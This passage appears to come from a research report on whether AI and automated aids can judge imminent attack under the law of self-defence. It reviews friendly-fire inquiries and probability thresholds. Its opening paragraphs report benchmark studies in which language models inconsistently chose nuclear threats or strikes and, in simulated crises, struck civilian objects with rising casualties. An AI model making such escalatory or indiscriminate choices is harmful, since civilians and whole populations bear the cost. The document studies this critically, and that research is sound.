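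Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, measured consistency on a much larger scale. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and put each version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, the same model, given the same facts, chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. GPT-5 was far more consistent in the car accident case, but that was a legal question on settled facts. Jensen and colleagues asked the models to choose a policy, and had no correct answers to compare the choices with.

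Two findings by Jensen and colleagues bear directly on self-defence. Models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea but only about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that this may reflect real differences in strategy, but the legal right of self-defence is the same for every state. Adding sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM. It had no significant effect on the other five models. Officials in a real crisis would very likely write such sentences.

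*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examines what models attack once fighting has begun. In 90 simulated crises, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 all struck civilian objects, from 0.9 times per simulation for Gemini to 3.47 for LLaMA. The average casualty score of their strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. This rise is a concern for self-defence too, because a response must remain proportionate for as long as it lasts.

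### How each kind scores

| | Right in clear cases | Defensible, and open about disagreement | Uses only facts known at the time | Gives reasons a person can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defence rules | Yes for rockets and missiles; unreliable for crewed aircraft | No: one built-in answer | Yes: live sensor data | Yes, but usually only afterwards |
| Arkin's governor and formal logics | Only if the facts fed into them are right | Only if someone codes the rival tests separately | Yes, if the inputs are | Yes: every step is visible |
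| Models of movement | Where behaviour resembles the training examples | No: a class or a score, with no law in it | Doubtful if labels record outcomes | Poorly |
| Language models | Good on textbook questions; uncertain on raw evidence | Capable of it, but answers can vary between runs | Doubtful for famous cases, whose endings they may recall | Fluent reasons that may not explain the verdict |

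None of the approaches in the table passes all four tests, but combining them helps somewhat. A language model could read the radio log and report whether an aircraft seems to be in distress, and a defeasible rule could then apply the exception. An officer could check the rule, but the verdict would still depend on how the model interpreted "distress".

### What a test of imminence would need

No one appears to have published an experiment in which a model uses the evidence available to a state or a captain to judge whether an attack is imminent. Existing methods would be enough to build one.

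The model would need raw evidence, such as radar tracks, intercepted messages and diplomatic cables, with nothing dated after the moment of decision. The cases should be fictional, or altered enough that a model cannot recall how they ended. Li and colleagues discarded any scenario that a model seemed to have memorised.

The experimenters could then change one fact at a time. The expected attack could be an hour, a week, six months or two years away, and the files could also vary in whether the weapon exists, whether the enemy can still turn back and whether a peaceful alternative remains. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 files. They would put each file to the model under each of the four legal tests and once more with no test named, for a total of 160 questions. Repeating every question five times with each of four pairs of countries would produce 3,200 answers.

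Many of those answers would be easy to mark even though lawyers disagree about imminence. Read narrowly, the strict test forbids force in all 32 files because no attack has begun. Under the temporal test, a longer interval should never make force easier to justify. The countries' names should make no difference when the facts, including each side's weapons, are the same. If the question names no test, a good answer would explain that the result depends on which test applies.

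The experimenters could check the model's reasons by removing the fact given as decisive and asking again. If the verdict stayed the same even though the remaining facts were not enough to support it, the stated reason probably did not produce the verdict. They could also add an advocate for each side, as Jeong and Lee did for the defence, and see how often argument alone reversed the verdict.

People would still have to judge the disputed files. If twelve lawyers from governments with different views of Article 51 each read all 32, they would produce 384 opinions. The experimenters could mark the model right or wrong on the files where all twelve agreed, and check whether it had reported the disagreement on the rest. The lawyers' opinions would be harder to obtain than the model's answers, because governments rarely want to commit in advance to what they would call imminent.

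## Misidentified threats: was the rule wrong, the information wrong or the reading wrong?

A model can be tested on invented files, but real crews have also had to judge whether an attack was coming, and some of their mistakes are unusually well documented. When a ship or missile battery fires on the wrong target, investigators collect the radar data, radio recordings and crew's testimony. They can then compare what the sensors detected with what the crew believed and what their orders required.

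The mistakes fall into three kinds:

- The rule was badly drawn, so even a crew that applied it correctly to true facts would attack something harmless or ignore a real threat.
- The information was false, because a sensor, a setting or an intelligence report was wrong.
- The reading was wrong, because people misread, overlooked or explained away information that was correct.

Automation helps most when people misread the information they have. A machine will still apply a bad rule, and it will act on false information unless someone has designed a cross-check. A useful question for each case is therefore whether a machine applying the written rule to the recorded data would have fired.

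### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, after one of them had fired at the cruiser's helicopter. During the fight an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry. His report, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), reconstructs the flight from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. Distances are in nautical miles.

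| Time (UTC) | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 miles away, sending a civilian identification code | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy"; some of the crew hear talk of an F-14 fighter |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, climbing | An operator checks the airline timetable; the flight had been due to leave 27 minutes before it did |
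| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | First radio warning, on a military frequency |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only the civilian code | An operator reports a military code that Iranian F-14s use; the ship tells its superiors that an F-14 is approaching |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers proposes to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner, and Rogers raises a hand to acknowledge him |
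| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | An operator begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, still climbing | Rogers turns the firing key; two missiles hit the aircraft at 13,500 feet |

After the shooting, the crew reported that their target had been at 7,800 feet and descending. The system had recorded it at nearly 13,000 feet and climbing steadily when the first missile was launched. Fogarty traced the lower figure to a moment 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreck was falling through that height.

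The military code was false information. The operator read aircraft codes with a separate device, which he had to point at the right area by hand. He had aimed it at the airport when the Airbus took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the aircraft flew on. Fogarty thought the device had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, whose signal carried unusually far in that day's weather.

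The reported descent, by contrast, was a misreading. The operator who reported it had the correct altitude on his own console. Fogarty suggested that he might have confused altitude with range, which was falling, or have called out ranges that others took for altitudes. Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. Rogers's air-defence adviser passed the report on without checking the console in front of him. Rogers was watching large displays that could not show altitude.

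### What a machine would have done with the same track

Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied only on the ship's system, he "might not have engaged". Two senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought that the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have treated the aircraft as unidentified and assumed hostile, and that it could have attacked from 13,000 feet.

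Rogers's list of reasons gives Crowe's argument some support. Fifteen of the reasons are legible in the released report. The recording contradicts only two, the descent and the military code, and casts doubt on a few more, such as the impression that the aircraft was manoeuvring to attack. Most of the others were true. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and the aircraft was flying towards the ship without answering. A program that added up signs of danger might therefore have reached Rogers's conclusion even with every error corrected.

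The released report omits the text of the rules of engagement, except for the captain's duty to defend his ship against an attack or the threat of an imminent one. But other rules can be tested against the recorded track. Under an order to fire on any silent, approaching aircraft within 20 miles, the ship would have destroyed the airliner more than a minute sooner than Rogers did. Under a rule that required a positive sign of attack, such as a fire-control radar or a dive, the ship would not have fired, because its system recorded no such sign. It would also have held fire under that rule if a real F-14 had approached with its radar off.

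These rules differ in what they assume when the evidence is unclear. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Crowe as saying Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to show that the aircraft had not come to join the battle. That approach treats the aircraft as a threat until something proves otherwise. Its civilian code could not prove that it wasn't a threat, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes and airline routes.

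The aircraft's failure to reply was also weak evidence of hostility. American ships sent nine warnings, five of them on a military frequency that airliners do not normally monitor. Fogarty thought that the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to listen to the civilian emergency frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. One was addressed to an "Iranian F-14". A program that treated each unanswered warning as a separate sign of hostility would have been badly wrong.

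The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft, and its captain judged that it was not a threat. He noted that it would not pass close to his ship, that it was sending no military radar signals, that F-14s had little ability to attack ships and that earlier flights had been harmless. Two trained crews read the same track in opposite ways, though the comparison is not quite fair to Rogers, because the aircraft was flying towards his ship and he was in a gun battle.

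Fogarty's proposed remedy shows how hard it is to write a better rule even after a disaster. He wanted Washington to tell Iran that American ships would presume an aircraft harmless only if it crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet, and he hoped that airlines would climb over land first. But the Airbus was on a short flight with an assigned altitude of 14,000 feet, so his rule would have left it under suspicion. Crist rejected the proposal. Crowe suggested a smaller change, which was to have the large displays show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. This would have corrected the worst misreading on the ship without involving any legal judgment.

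Fogarty, Crist and Crowe all concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably on what he was told. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, but the two governments settled in 1996 before the court ruled. So no court has decided whether a captain legally "knows" an altitude that his ship's computer has recorded but his crew misreports.

### USS Stark

The year before, the crew of USS *Stark* had made the opposite mistake. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter flew down the Persian Gulf on a course Iraqi pilots used to attack ships. Iraq was at war with Iran, not with the United States. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp investigated, and the US Navy (2018) has released his findings with the opinions section blacked out.

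American forces had tracked the fighter for about an hour, and another warship was relaying its position to the *Stark*. At 21:03, with the aircraft 43 miles away, an operator asked permission to send the standard radio warning. The officer in charge answered, "No, wait". About two minutes later, at 32.5 miles, the pilot turned towards the ship, and nobody in the operations room noticed. He fired his first missile at 21:07. The officer then saw the turn, sent for the captain and ordered a warning. The operator sent two, neither in the required wording. The *Stark* never fired a weapon, and both missiles hit it at about 21:09, killing 37 sailors.

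The rules were not the problem. Under them, crews were to ask a potentially hostile aircraft for its identity and intentions, repeat the request, and take stronger steps if it kept coming. The rules also included the statement, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The tracking information was accurate, but the officers misread it because they expected the aircraft to fly past. That expectation had some basis, since Iraqi pilots had flown the same profile twice that morning without attacking an American ship. But intelligence officers had warned the *Stark* about indiscriminate attacks.

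A machine applying these rules would have sent the first warning at 43 miles or earlier. It would also have detected the turn at once, because an aircraft whose bearing stays constant while its range shrinks is on a collision course. That would have given the crew two extra minutes to call the captain, aim a radar at the fighter and turn the ship to give its weapons a clear field of fire. The ship's automatic gun was in standby throughout. In automatic mode it might have hit an incoming missile, although it had an intermittent fault.

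It is much less certain that the machine would have fired at the pilot before he launched. The order to fire at 20 miles would have come too late to protect the *Stark*, because by the usual account he released the first missile at 22.5 miles, yet the same limit would have killed the passengers of Flight 655 sooner. A 40-mile limit might have protected the *Stark*, but the *Vincennes* would then have fired on the Airbus when it was at about 4,000 feet, two minutes after take-off.

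The Iraqi pilot also misidentified his target. According to a Pentagon account in the *Los Angeles Times* article *Iraq Declares Stark Was Inside War Zone; Pentagon Denies It*, he "felt assured" that the ship was inside a zone that Iran had declared closed, so it had to be Iranian or helping Iran. American records put the ship well outside the zone. He had applied a location-based rule to a false position. With the right position, the same rule would have saved the *Stark*, but it would still have exposed any neutral ship that strayed into the zone to attack.

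The rules revised after this attack were in force when Rogers fired. The revision was meant to correct one kind of error, and a much deadlier error of the other kind followed shortly after. That order of events alone doesn't prove that the revision caused the second disaster.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In two shootdowns during the invasion of Iraq, the computer itself misclassified the aircraft. In one of them, in March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters.

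A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad, because they covered the many types in use around the world when they could have been limited to the threat from Iraq. A Tornado descending towards its base met these criteria. The jet also didn't reply when the battery's crew asked it to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules for self-defence.

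A machine applying the written rule would also have fired, perhaps sooner. The board noted that the crew's training had focused on recognising threats in general rather than on spotting false alarms. The human supervisors were therefore poorly prepared for the one task that might have saved the aircraft.

On 2 April another Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot had fired at a Patriot battery's radar after receiving a warning that a radar was locked on to him. Nobody was hurt, but each side had treated the other's defensive equipment as a sign of attack. Narrower criteria would have made such errors less likely, but would also have meant missing a type of missile that the designers had not expected.

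### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq in retaliation for the killing of Soleimani. Hours later, an Iranian air-defence crew was waiting for an American response when a Ukrainian Boeing 737 took off from Tehran. The crew fired two missiles at the plane, killing all 176 people on board, and Iran denied responsibility for three days.

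Iran's civil aviation investigators blamed a misaligned radar. The crew had failed to realign it with north after moving their missile unit, which left an error of 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran therefore appeared on the screen to be flying towards the city. The operator tried to report it to his command centre, but the message did not get through. He then fired without the approval his orders required.

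The information was false, but following the written rule would still have prevented the attack. A machine that required approval would not have fired without it, even while displaying an approaching target. It might also have detected the error, because the wrong alignment shifted every aircraft on the screen by the same angle. A program that compared the unit's tracks with those of civil radar could have detected this shift long before the airliner took off, but it would have needed a working connection, which the crew lacked.

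A Canadian forensic team reported in 2021 finding no evidence of a premeditated attack. It criticised Iran for leaving its airspace open and for publishing an account without supporting evidence. The claim of a misalignment therefore rests largely on the word of the government responsible for the shooting.

### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul. A suicide bomber had killed about 170 Afghans and 13 American service members at the airport three days earlier. The military said that it had acted in self-defence and eliminated an imminent threat from the Islamic State group. In fact, it had killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

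Intelligence reports had warned of an attacker in a white Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. Drone operators followed Ahmadi for about eight hours as he drove to work, picked up colleagues and loaded containers of water. Analysts thought the containers held explosives. The video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, later found no violation of the law, but did find errors in carrying out the strike, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns.

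The error was mostly misreading, because the cameras had recorded an ordinary working day. The tip about the car was also far too general to identify anyone, though it might have been accurate. Whether a machine would have allowed the strike depends on its role. If analysts had typed in "explosives loaded", a program checking the conditions for self-defence would have found an armed attacker near a crowded airport and approved the strike. A program that only searched the video for children might have stopped the strike.

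The analysts in Kabul had hours, compared with minutes for Rogers, but the extra time did not correct their mistake. They used much of it to collect details that fitted their first suspicion. A model that updated its estimate after every stop could have done the same if it had learned from those analysts which errands looked suspicious.

The official account also changed. Officials first cited a second explosion as evidence of a bomb in the car, and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the strike "righteous". After journalists traced Ahmadi's movements, the military admitted on 17 September that all the victims were civilians and that the second blast had probably come from a gas cylinder. For nearly three weeks, anyone compiling a database of such strikes would have recorded this one as a prevented attack.

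### Friendly aircraft, 2024 to 2026

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was defending an American carrier group in the Red Sea against missiles and drones from Yemen's Houthi movement. It fired on two American F/A-18s, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. Both crew members of the jet it hit ejected and were rescued. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had identified that jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. A fighter descending towards its carrier can look much like a subsonic cruise missile.

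Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) draws on the Navy's investigation, which described a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. In a statement that Janes quotes, the Navy also blamed a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, the naval term for subordinates speaking up when a superior is about to make a mistake. On the *Vincennes*, an officer had at least called out that the aircraft might be an airliner.

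The information was therefore partly at fault, and so was the crew's reading of it. Replaying the track through the ship's rules would show how much a machine could have helped, but only if the replay reproduced the equipment faults. A program that received no identification signal from the jet would have lacked the best evidence that the jet was friendly.

The investigators judged the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose. The mistake killed nobody, whereas the *Vincennes* inquiry had cleared a captain whose mistake killed 290 people. The difference is defensible if reasonableness depends on what each captain could have known and done, but it means a model could not learn these verdicts from the damage each mistake caused.

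The 2026 war with Iran has added more cases, but apparently no findings have been published. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three F-15E fighters on the night of 1 March, Washington time. All six crew members survived. Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* reports that Qatar shot down two Iranian bombers the same week, so the danger from aircraft was real.

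Unofficial reports blame a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) describes footage that, if genuine, suggests the pilot fired from a distance at which he could probably have recognised the aircraft. That would suggest he misread what he saw. But a controller may have given him a false identification, or he may have had orders to treat any aircraft in the area as hostile. Outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations is correct.

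On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what the military called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that the incident followed Iranian drone and missile threats, and that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet. The pilot survived, and the military is still investigating.

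### The alarm that Petrov did not believe

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He correctly told them it was a malfunction. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

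Petrov later explained that he did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He said he had been far from certain.

The information was false, and a person corrected it. A fixed rule that passed on every high-confidence satellite warning would have reported an attack to the Soviet leadership. The leaders would still have had to decide whether to launch, but they would have had only minutes to do so, during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War.

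A different fixed rule would have done as well as Petrov. The system would not have raised an alarm if it had required both satellites and ground radar to detect the missiles. But ground radar detects a missile only after it rises above the horizon, so waiting for it would have used up roughly half the warning time. Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles would be more dangerous to turn into a rule. An enemy who learned that the system ignored attacks by five missiles or fewer could aim five at the country's command centres.

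### The cases by kind of failure

| Case | Main failure | Other failures | Would a machine applying the written rule to the recorded data have fired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet satellite alarm, 1983 | Information: sunlight taken for launches | None by Petrov, who overrode the alarm | It would have reported an attack if satellites alone were enough |
| USS *Stark*, 1987 | Reading: crew expected the fighter to fly past | Information: Iraqi pilot had the ship's position wrong | Probably at the missiles; uncertain for the aircraft |
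| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | Reading: climb reported as descent | Information: military code from another aircraft | Yes if silence and approach were enough; no if it needed a positive sign of attack |
| Patriot batteries, 2003 | Rule: missile criteria that friendly jets could meet | Information: no identification signal from the Tornado | Yes |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Information: misaligned radar | Operator fired without approval | No, if approval was compulsory |
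| Kabul, 2021 | Reading: ordinary errands taken for an attack | Information: a tip too general to identify anyone | Yes, if it accepted the analysts' labels |
| USS *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Reading: jet taken for a missile | Information: failed equipment | Unclear without the track data |
| Kuwait and Hormuz, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Unknown |

### What the investigations leave out

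Investigators write long reports when something has gone badly wrong, but usually have nothing to investigate when a captain correctly holds fire. Counting the rows therefore cannot show that misreading is the most common cause, or what share of such errors machines would have prevented.

Fogarty's report contains rare information about the missing cases. In the month before the *Vincennes* fired, American ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times. In 125 cases the aircraft belonged to the Iranian military, and in two it was an airliner. The report gives only a few lines of totals for these encounters and spends most of its length on seven minutes of one flight. The tracks from those 150 encounters would be more useful to anyone designing a rule, because they would show how often aircraft that stayed silent, approached directly or sent a military code turned out to be harmless.

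On 8 June 1988 the frigate USS *Halyburton* repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as the ship directed and almost collided with another airliner. Dubai's air traffic controllers protested, which is why the near miss is on record, and the American embassy apologised. A machine that issued warnings more readily than people do could have caused more of these encounters, even though rules of engagement treat a warning as the safe first step.

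The sample is also lopsided. Only one case in the table, the *Stark*, involves a real attack that a crew failed to stop, so a rule that never allowed anyone to fire would have prevented nearly every wrongful death on the list. Engineers who tuned a system on these disasters would probably make it too slow to fire, though commanders who had only the *Stark* in mind might make it too quick.

The investigations had limits because the investigators knew how each incident ended, and many of them worked for the military whose conduct they were judging. Early official accounts were less reliable still. Crowe first told reporters that the Airbus had been diving and outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts this with Fogarty's finding that the plane was climbing inside the corridor. Fogarty's report also left gaps.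 The ship's warnings had described it as operating in international waters, but Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that the ship was in Iranian waters when it fired.

Some of the missing cases involve bad decisions. A strike on a supposed bomber destroys much of the evidence about whether he was one, and few victims have an American employer and foreign reporters to establish their innocence. Some wrongful strikes almost certainly still appear in official records as successful self-defence. Petrov's decision stayed secret for years and became public through the recollections of the officers involved, which no published investigation has confirmed.

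Aegis ships can already record their tracks, so to fill part of the gap, a navy could keep a random sample of uneventful encounters and ask officers to judge each one without knowing how it ended. The sample would still contain few real attacks, but unlike an inquiry into a disaster, it would show how a proposed rule performs in ordinary encounters.

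## Probability: how likely an attack must be, and who sets the threshold

Almost every aircraft that passes a warship is harmless, and governments threaten each other far more often than they attack. A system that predicts attacks has to find a few real threats among many false ones, so even if it is very accurate, most of its alarms may be false. Better accuracy would reduce false alarms, but it would not settle how likely an attack must be before force is lawful.

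### What a predictive aid produces

Predictive aids look for patterns that preceded past attacks and measure how closely the present situation resembles them. Deeks and colleagues cite a study in which machine learning detected changes in news coverage in authoritarian states before armed conflict. The output is usually a number. Israel's Lavender system, as Roscini describes it, scores individual Palestinians from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or to Islamic Jihad.

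A score of 90 means a 90% probability only if about nine in ten of the cases that receive it turn out to be real. Engineers call a system that meets this test calibrated, and they can check whether it does only by comparing many scores with what later proved true.

Even a calibrated probability can't show that an attack is imminent unless it states the period it covers. Suppose a model estimates a 10% risk each year that one state will attack another. If each year's risk is independent of the last, the chance of at least one attack within ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A minister who hears only of "a 65% chance of attack" may think the danger urgent, although the same model puts the chance of an attack this month below 1%.

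The law also requires a yes-or-no finding on whether a state had sufficient grounds to treat an attack as imminent. Somebody therefore has to decide how probable the attack must be for the answer to be yes.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Bayes' rule shows how far a warning should change an estimate. Let *H* mean that a track on the radar is hostile and *F* that the system flags it:

P(*H* given *F*) = P(*F* given *H*) × P(*H*) / [P(*F* given *H*) × P(*H*) + P(*F* given not *H*) × P(not *H*)]

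P(*H*) is the base rate, the share of all tracks that are hostile. The numerator is the share of all tracks that are both hostile and flagged, and the denominator is the share that the system flags, rightly or wrongly.

Suppose a system follows 10,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile. It catches 99% of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On average, it flags 9.9 hostile tracks and 99.9 harmless ones, so the probability that a flagged track is hostile is 9.9 / 109.8, or about 9%. The manufacturer could truthfully call this system 99% accurate, and a captain might easily take that to mean that a flagged aircraft is 99% likely to be hostile.

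The flag is still useful, because it raises the probability from 0.1% to 9% and gives the crew a good reason to look again. If a second sensor with the same error rates also flags the track, the probability rises to about 91%, provided the sensors' errors are independent. Often they aren't, because two programs that both judge by speed and height will misjudge the same airliner. An enemy can also forge several signals at once. Deeks and colleagues describe an attacker who takes over computers in a third country, launches a cyber attack from them and plants false messages, so that the victim's algorithm blames the third country and strikes back at it.

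The probability that a flagged track is hostile also depends on where the ship is. If one track in ten is hostile, as might happen in a war zone, a track flagged once by the same system has a 92% chance of being hostile. Somebody has to choose this base rate, and the choice is rarely obvious. For the airliner that approached the *Vincennes*, a program could have used the share of hostile aircraft among all flights over the Gulf, among flights from Bandar Abbas, or among aircraft approaching a ship in a gun battle. Each would have given a different probability. Deeks and colleagues warn that programmers may also build in faulty preconceptions about particular states, which could make the base rate too high for a country they distrust.

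### Deriving a threshold

Decision theory offers a way to calculate how high the probability must be. Let *p* be the probability of attack, *M* the cost of a mistaken strike and *A* the cost of a missed attack. If the captain fires, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *M*, because the strike is a mistake only if the aircraft is harmless. If the captain holds fire, the expected cost is *p* × *A*. Firing costs less when (1 − *p*) × *M* < *p* × *A*, which rearranges to:

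> Fire if *p* > *M* / (*M* + *A*).

The crew of the *Vincennes* killed 290 people by mistake, and 37 sailors died on the *Stark* when its crew failed to stop an attack. With those losses, the threshold is 290 / (290 + 37), or about 89%. If a missed attack would sink the ship and kill 350 people, the threshold falls to 290 / (290 + 350), or about 45%. In the example of the 10,000 tracks, the probability of an attack would be far below both thresholds after a single flag and above both after two independent flags.

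These figures assume that every life counts equally, that a strike always stops a real attack, and that a correct strike costs nothing. Changing either of the first two assumptions moves the threshold a good deal:

| Assumption | 37 lives at risk | 350 lives at risk |
|---|---|---|
| All lives count equally and the strike always works | 89% | 45% |
| The crew's lives count double | 80% | 29% |
| The strike stops a real attack only half the time | 94% | 62% |

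The law doesn't specify which row a programmer should use. Bethlehem's factors include the probability of an attack and the harm it would do, but no rule for weighing one against the other. The law of self-defence also doesn't specify how many passengers a captain may put at risk to protect one sailor.

For a government, the harms are harder to list. Deeks and colleagues suggest that a state could estimate the damage it would suffer if it waited, the damage it would cause by striking unnecessarily, and the damage its enemy would do in return. Retaliation makes a mistaken strike more harmful and so raises the threshold. Health officials routinely compare the effects of false positives and false negatives in this way, but Deeks and colleagues doubt that political and military leaders make such detailed comparisons before using force.

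### Where the arithmetic departs from the law

A 45% threshold allows a captain to fire on an aircraft that is probably harmless. This is hard to reconcile with a legal test based on belief. In *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, Allhoff (2019) summarises the domestic rule as requiring a person to reasonably believe that force is necessary against an imminent and unlawful attack. Someone who puts the chance of an attack at 46% may reasonably believe that there is a serious risk, but would not ordinarily claim to believe that an attack is coming.

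The gap widens as the feared harm grows. Suppose a mistaken strike on a weapons programme would kill 10,000 people and a missed nuclear attack would kill 10 million. The threshold is then about 0.1%, so the formula permits force when there is a 99.8% chance that no attack would ever come. In 2004 a satirist parodied this reasoning in reply to the American judge Richard Posner, who had opened a debate about preventive war. The satirist conceded that an attack from the moon was very unlikely, but described possible consequences so terrible that the expected harm was still enormous (quoted in Healy, 2004, *Invading the Moon*).

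Eric Posner and Alan Sykes modelled the decision to use force against "rogue" states in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* (2005), and argued that under certain conditions the law should extend self-defence beyond imminent threats. But their model concerns what would be best for the world, which is a reason to change the law, and a decision aid that applied it today would misstate the present rules. The Security Council condemned Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor even though Israel feared an Iraqi nuclear bomb.

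The formula can also be stricter than the law. With 37 lives at risk, a captain following it would hold fire even if the probability of an attack were 80%. Yet a captain with good grounds for thinking an attack that likely could probably show hostile intent under American rules of engagement, which do not require comparing the number of crew with the number of people they might kill.

### The value of waiting

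The formula compares firing now with never firing, but a captain can often wait a little and decide with better evidence. Suppose an attack is 60% likely and would kill 350 people. The probability exceeds the 45% threshold, so under the formula the captain should fire. The expected number of innocent deaths from firing is 0.4 × 290 = 116.

Now suppose the captain waits another 30 seconds to see whether the aircraft turns away, and fires only if it keeps coming. This sign is right nine times in ten, whether the aircraft is hostile or harmless. The expected loss from a mistaken strike is then 0.4 × 0.1 × 290 = 11.6 lives, and from a missed attack 0.6 × 0.1 × 350 = 21 lives. The total is about 33 lives, less than a third of the expected loss from firing at once.

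Waiting is also risky, because a hostile pilot may attack first. With these numbers, waiting is still better unless a hostile aircraft has more than a 44% chance of attacking successfully within the 30 seconds. A program that fired as soon as the probability crossed the threshold, without making this comparison, would kill more people on average.

This gives a practical reason for requiring an attack to be close in time. A state that expects an attack in two years can learn a great deal before then, and if it strikes early, it acts without that evidence. The last-window test also allows waiting, but the government has to judge correctly when its last chance will come.

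Another benefit of waiting is that the threat may disappear. The usual argument for preventive war is that the enemy is growing stronger, so it is better to fight sooner. An essay from the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, replies that leaders can almost never be sure enough that a war is coming to justify the certain harm of starting one. Conflicts often cool, and enemies sometimes become allies.

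### How certain a defender must be

Lawyers have mostly used adjectives to describe how certain an attack must be. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius wrote in 1625 that the danger must be "immediate and certain" (quoted in Roscini). *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* sets nearly the same standard, requiring a state that strikes first in self-defence to be "virtually certain" that an attack is coming, and also of who will launch it, when and where.

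Bethlehem's "reasonable and objective basis" demands less, since a state can have one without knowing the target. The two formulas could therefore lead to opposite answers when a government has good evidence of a coming attack but not of its target. Just Security's *Self-Defense in International Law* places Bethlehem's phrase below two standards that courts use, proof beyond reasonable doubt and "clear and convincing" evidence, but finds its exact position unclear.

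The International Court of Justice has not given a number either. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) groups the Court's phrases, such as "sufficiency of evidence" and "fully conclusive evidence", into three standards. One requires only that one party's evidence outweigh the other's, while the highest requires near-certainty. *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* calls the standard for self-defence a pressing question that lawyers have largely overlooked.

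These standards mainly concern whether an attack has happened and who carried it out. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court did not accept serial numbers matching those of Iranian mines as proof that Iran had laid the mine that hit an American warship. If the Court requires stronger evidence than that for a past attack, a government would struggle to satisfy it with a statistical forecast of a future one, although the Court has never had to decide such a case.

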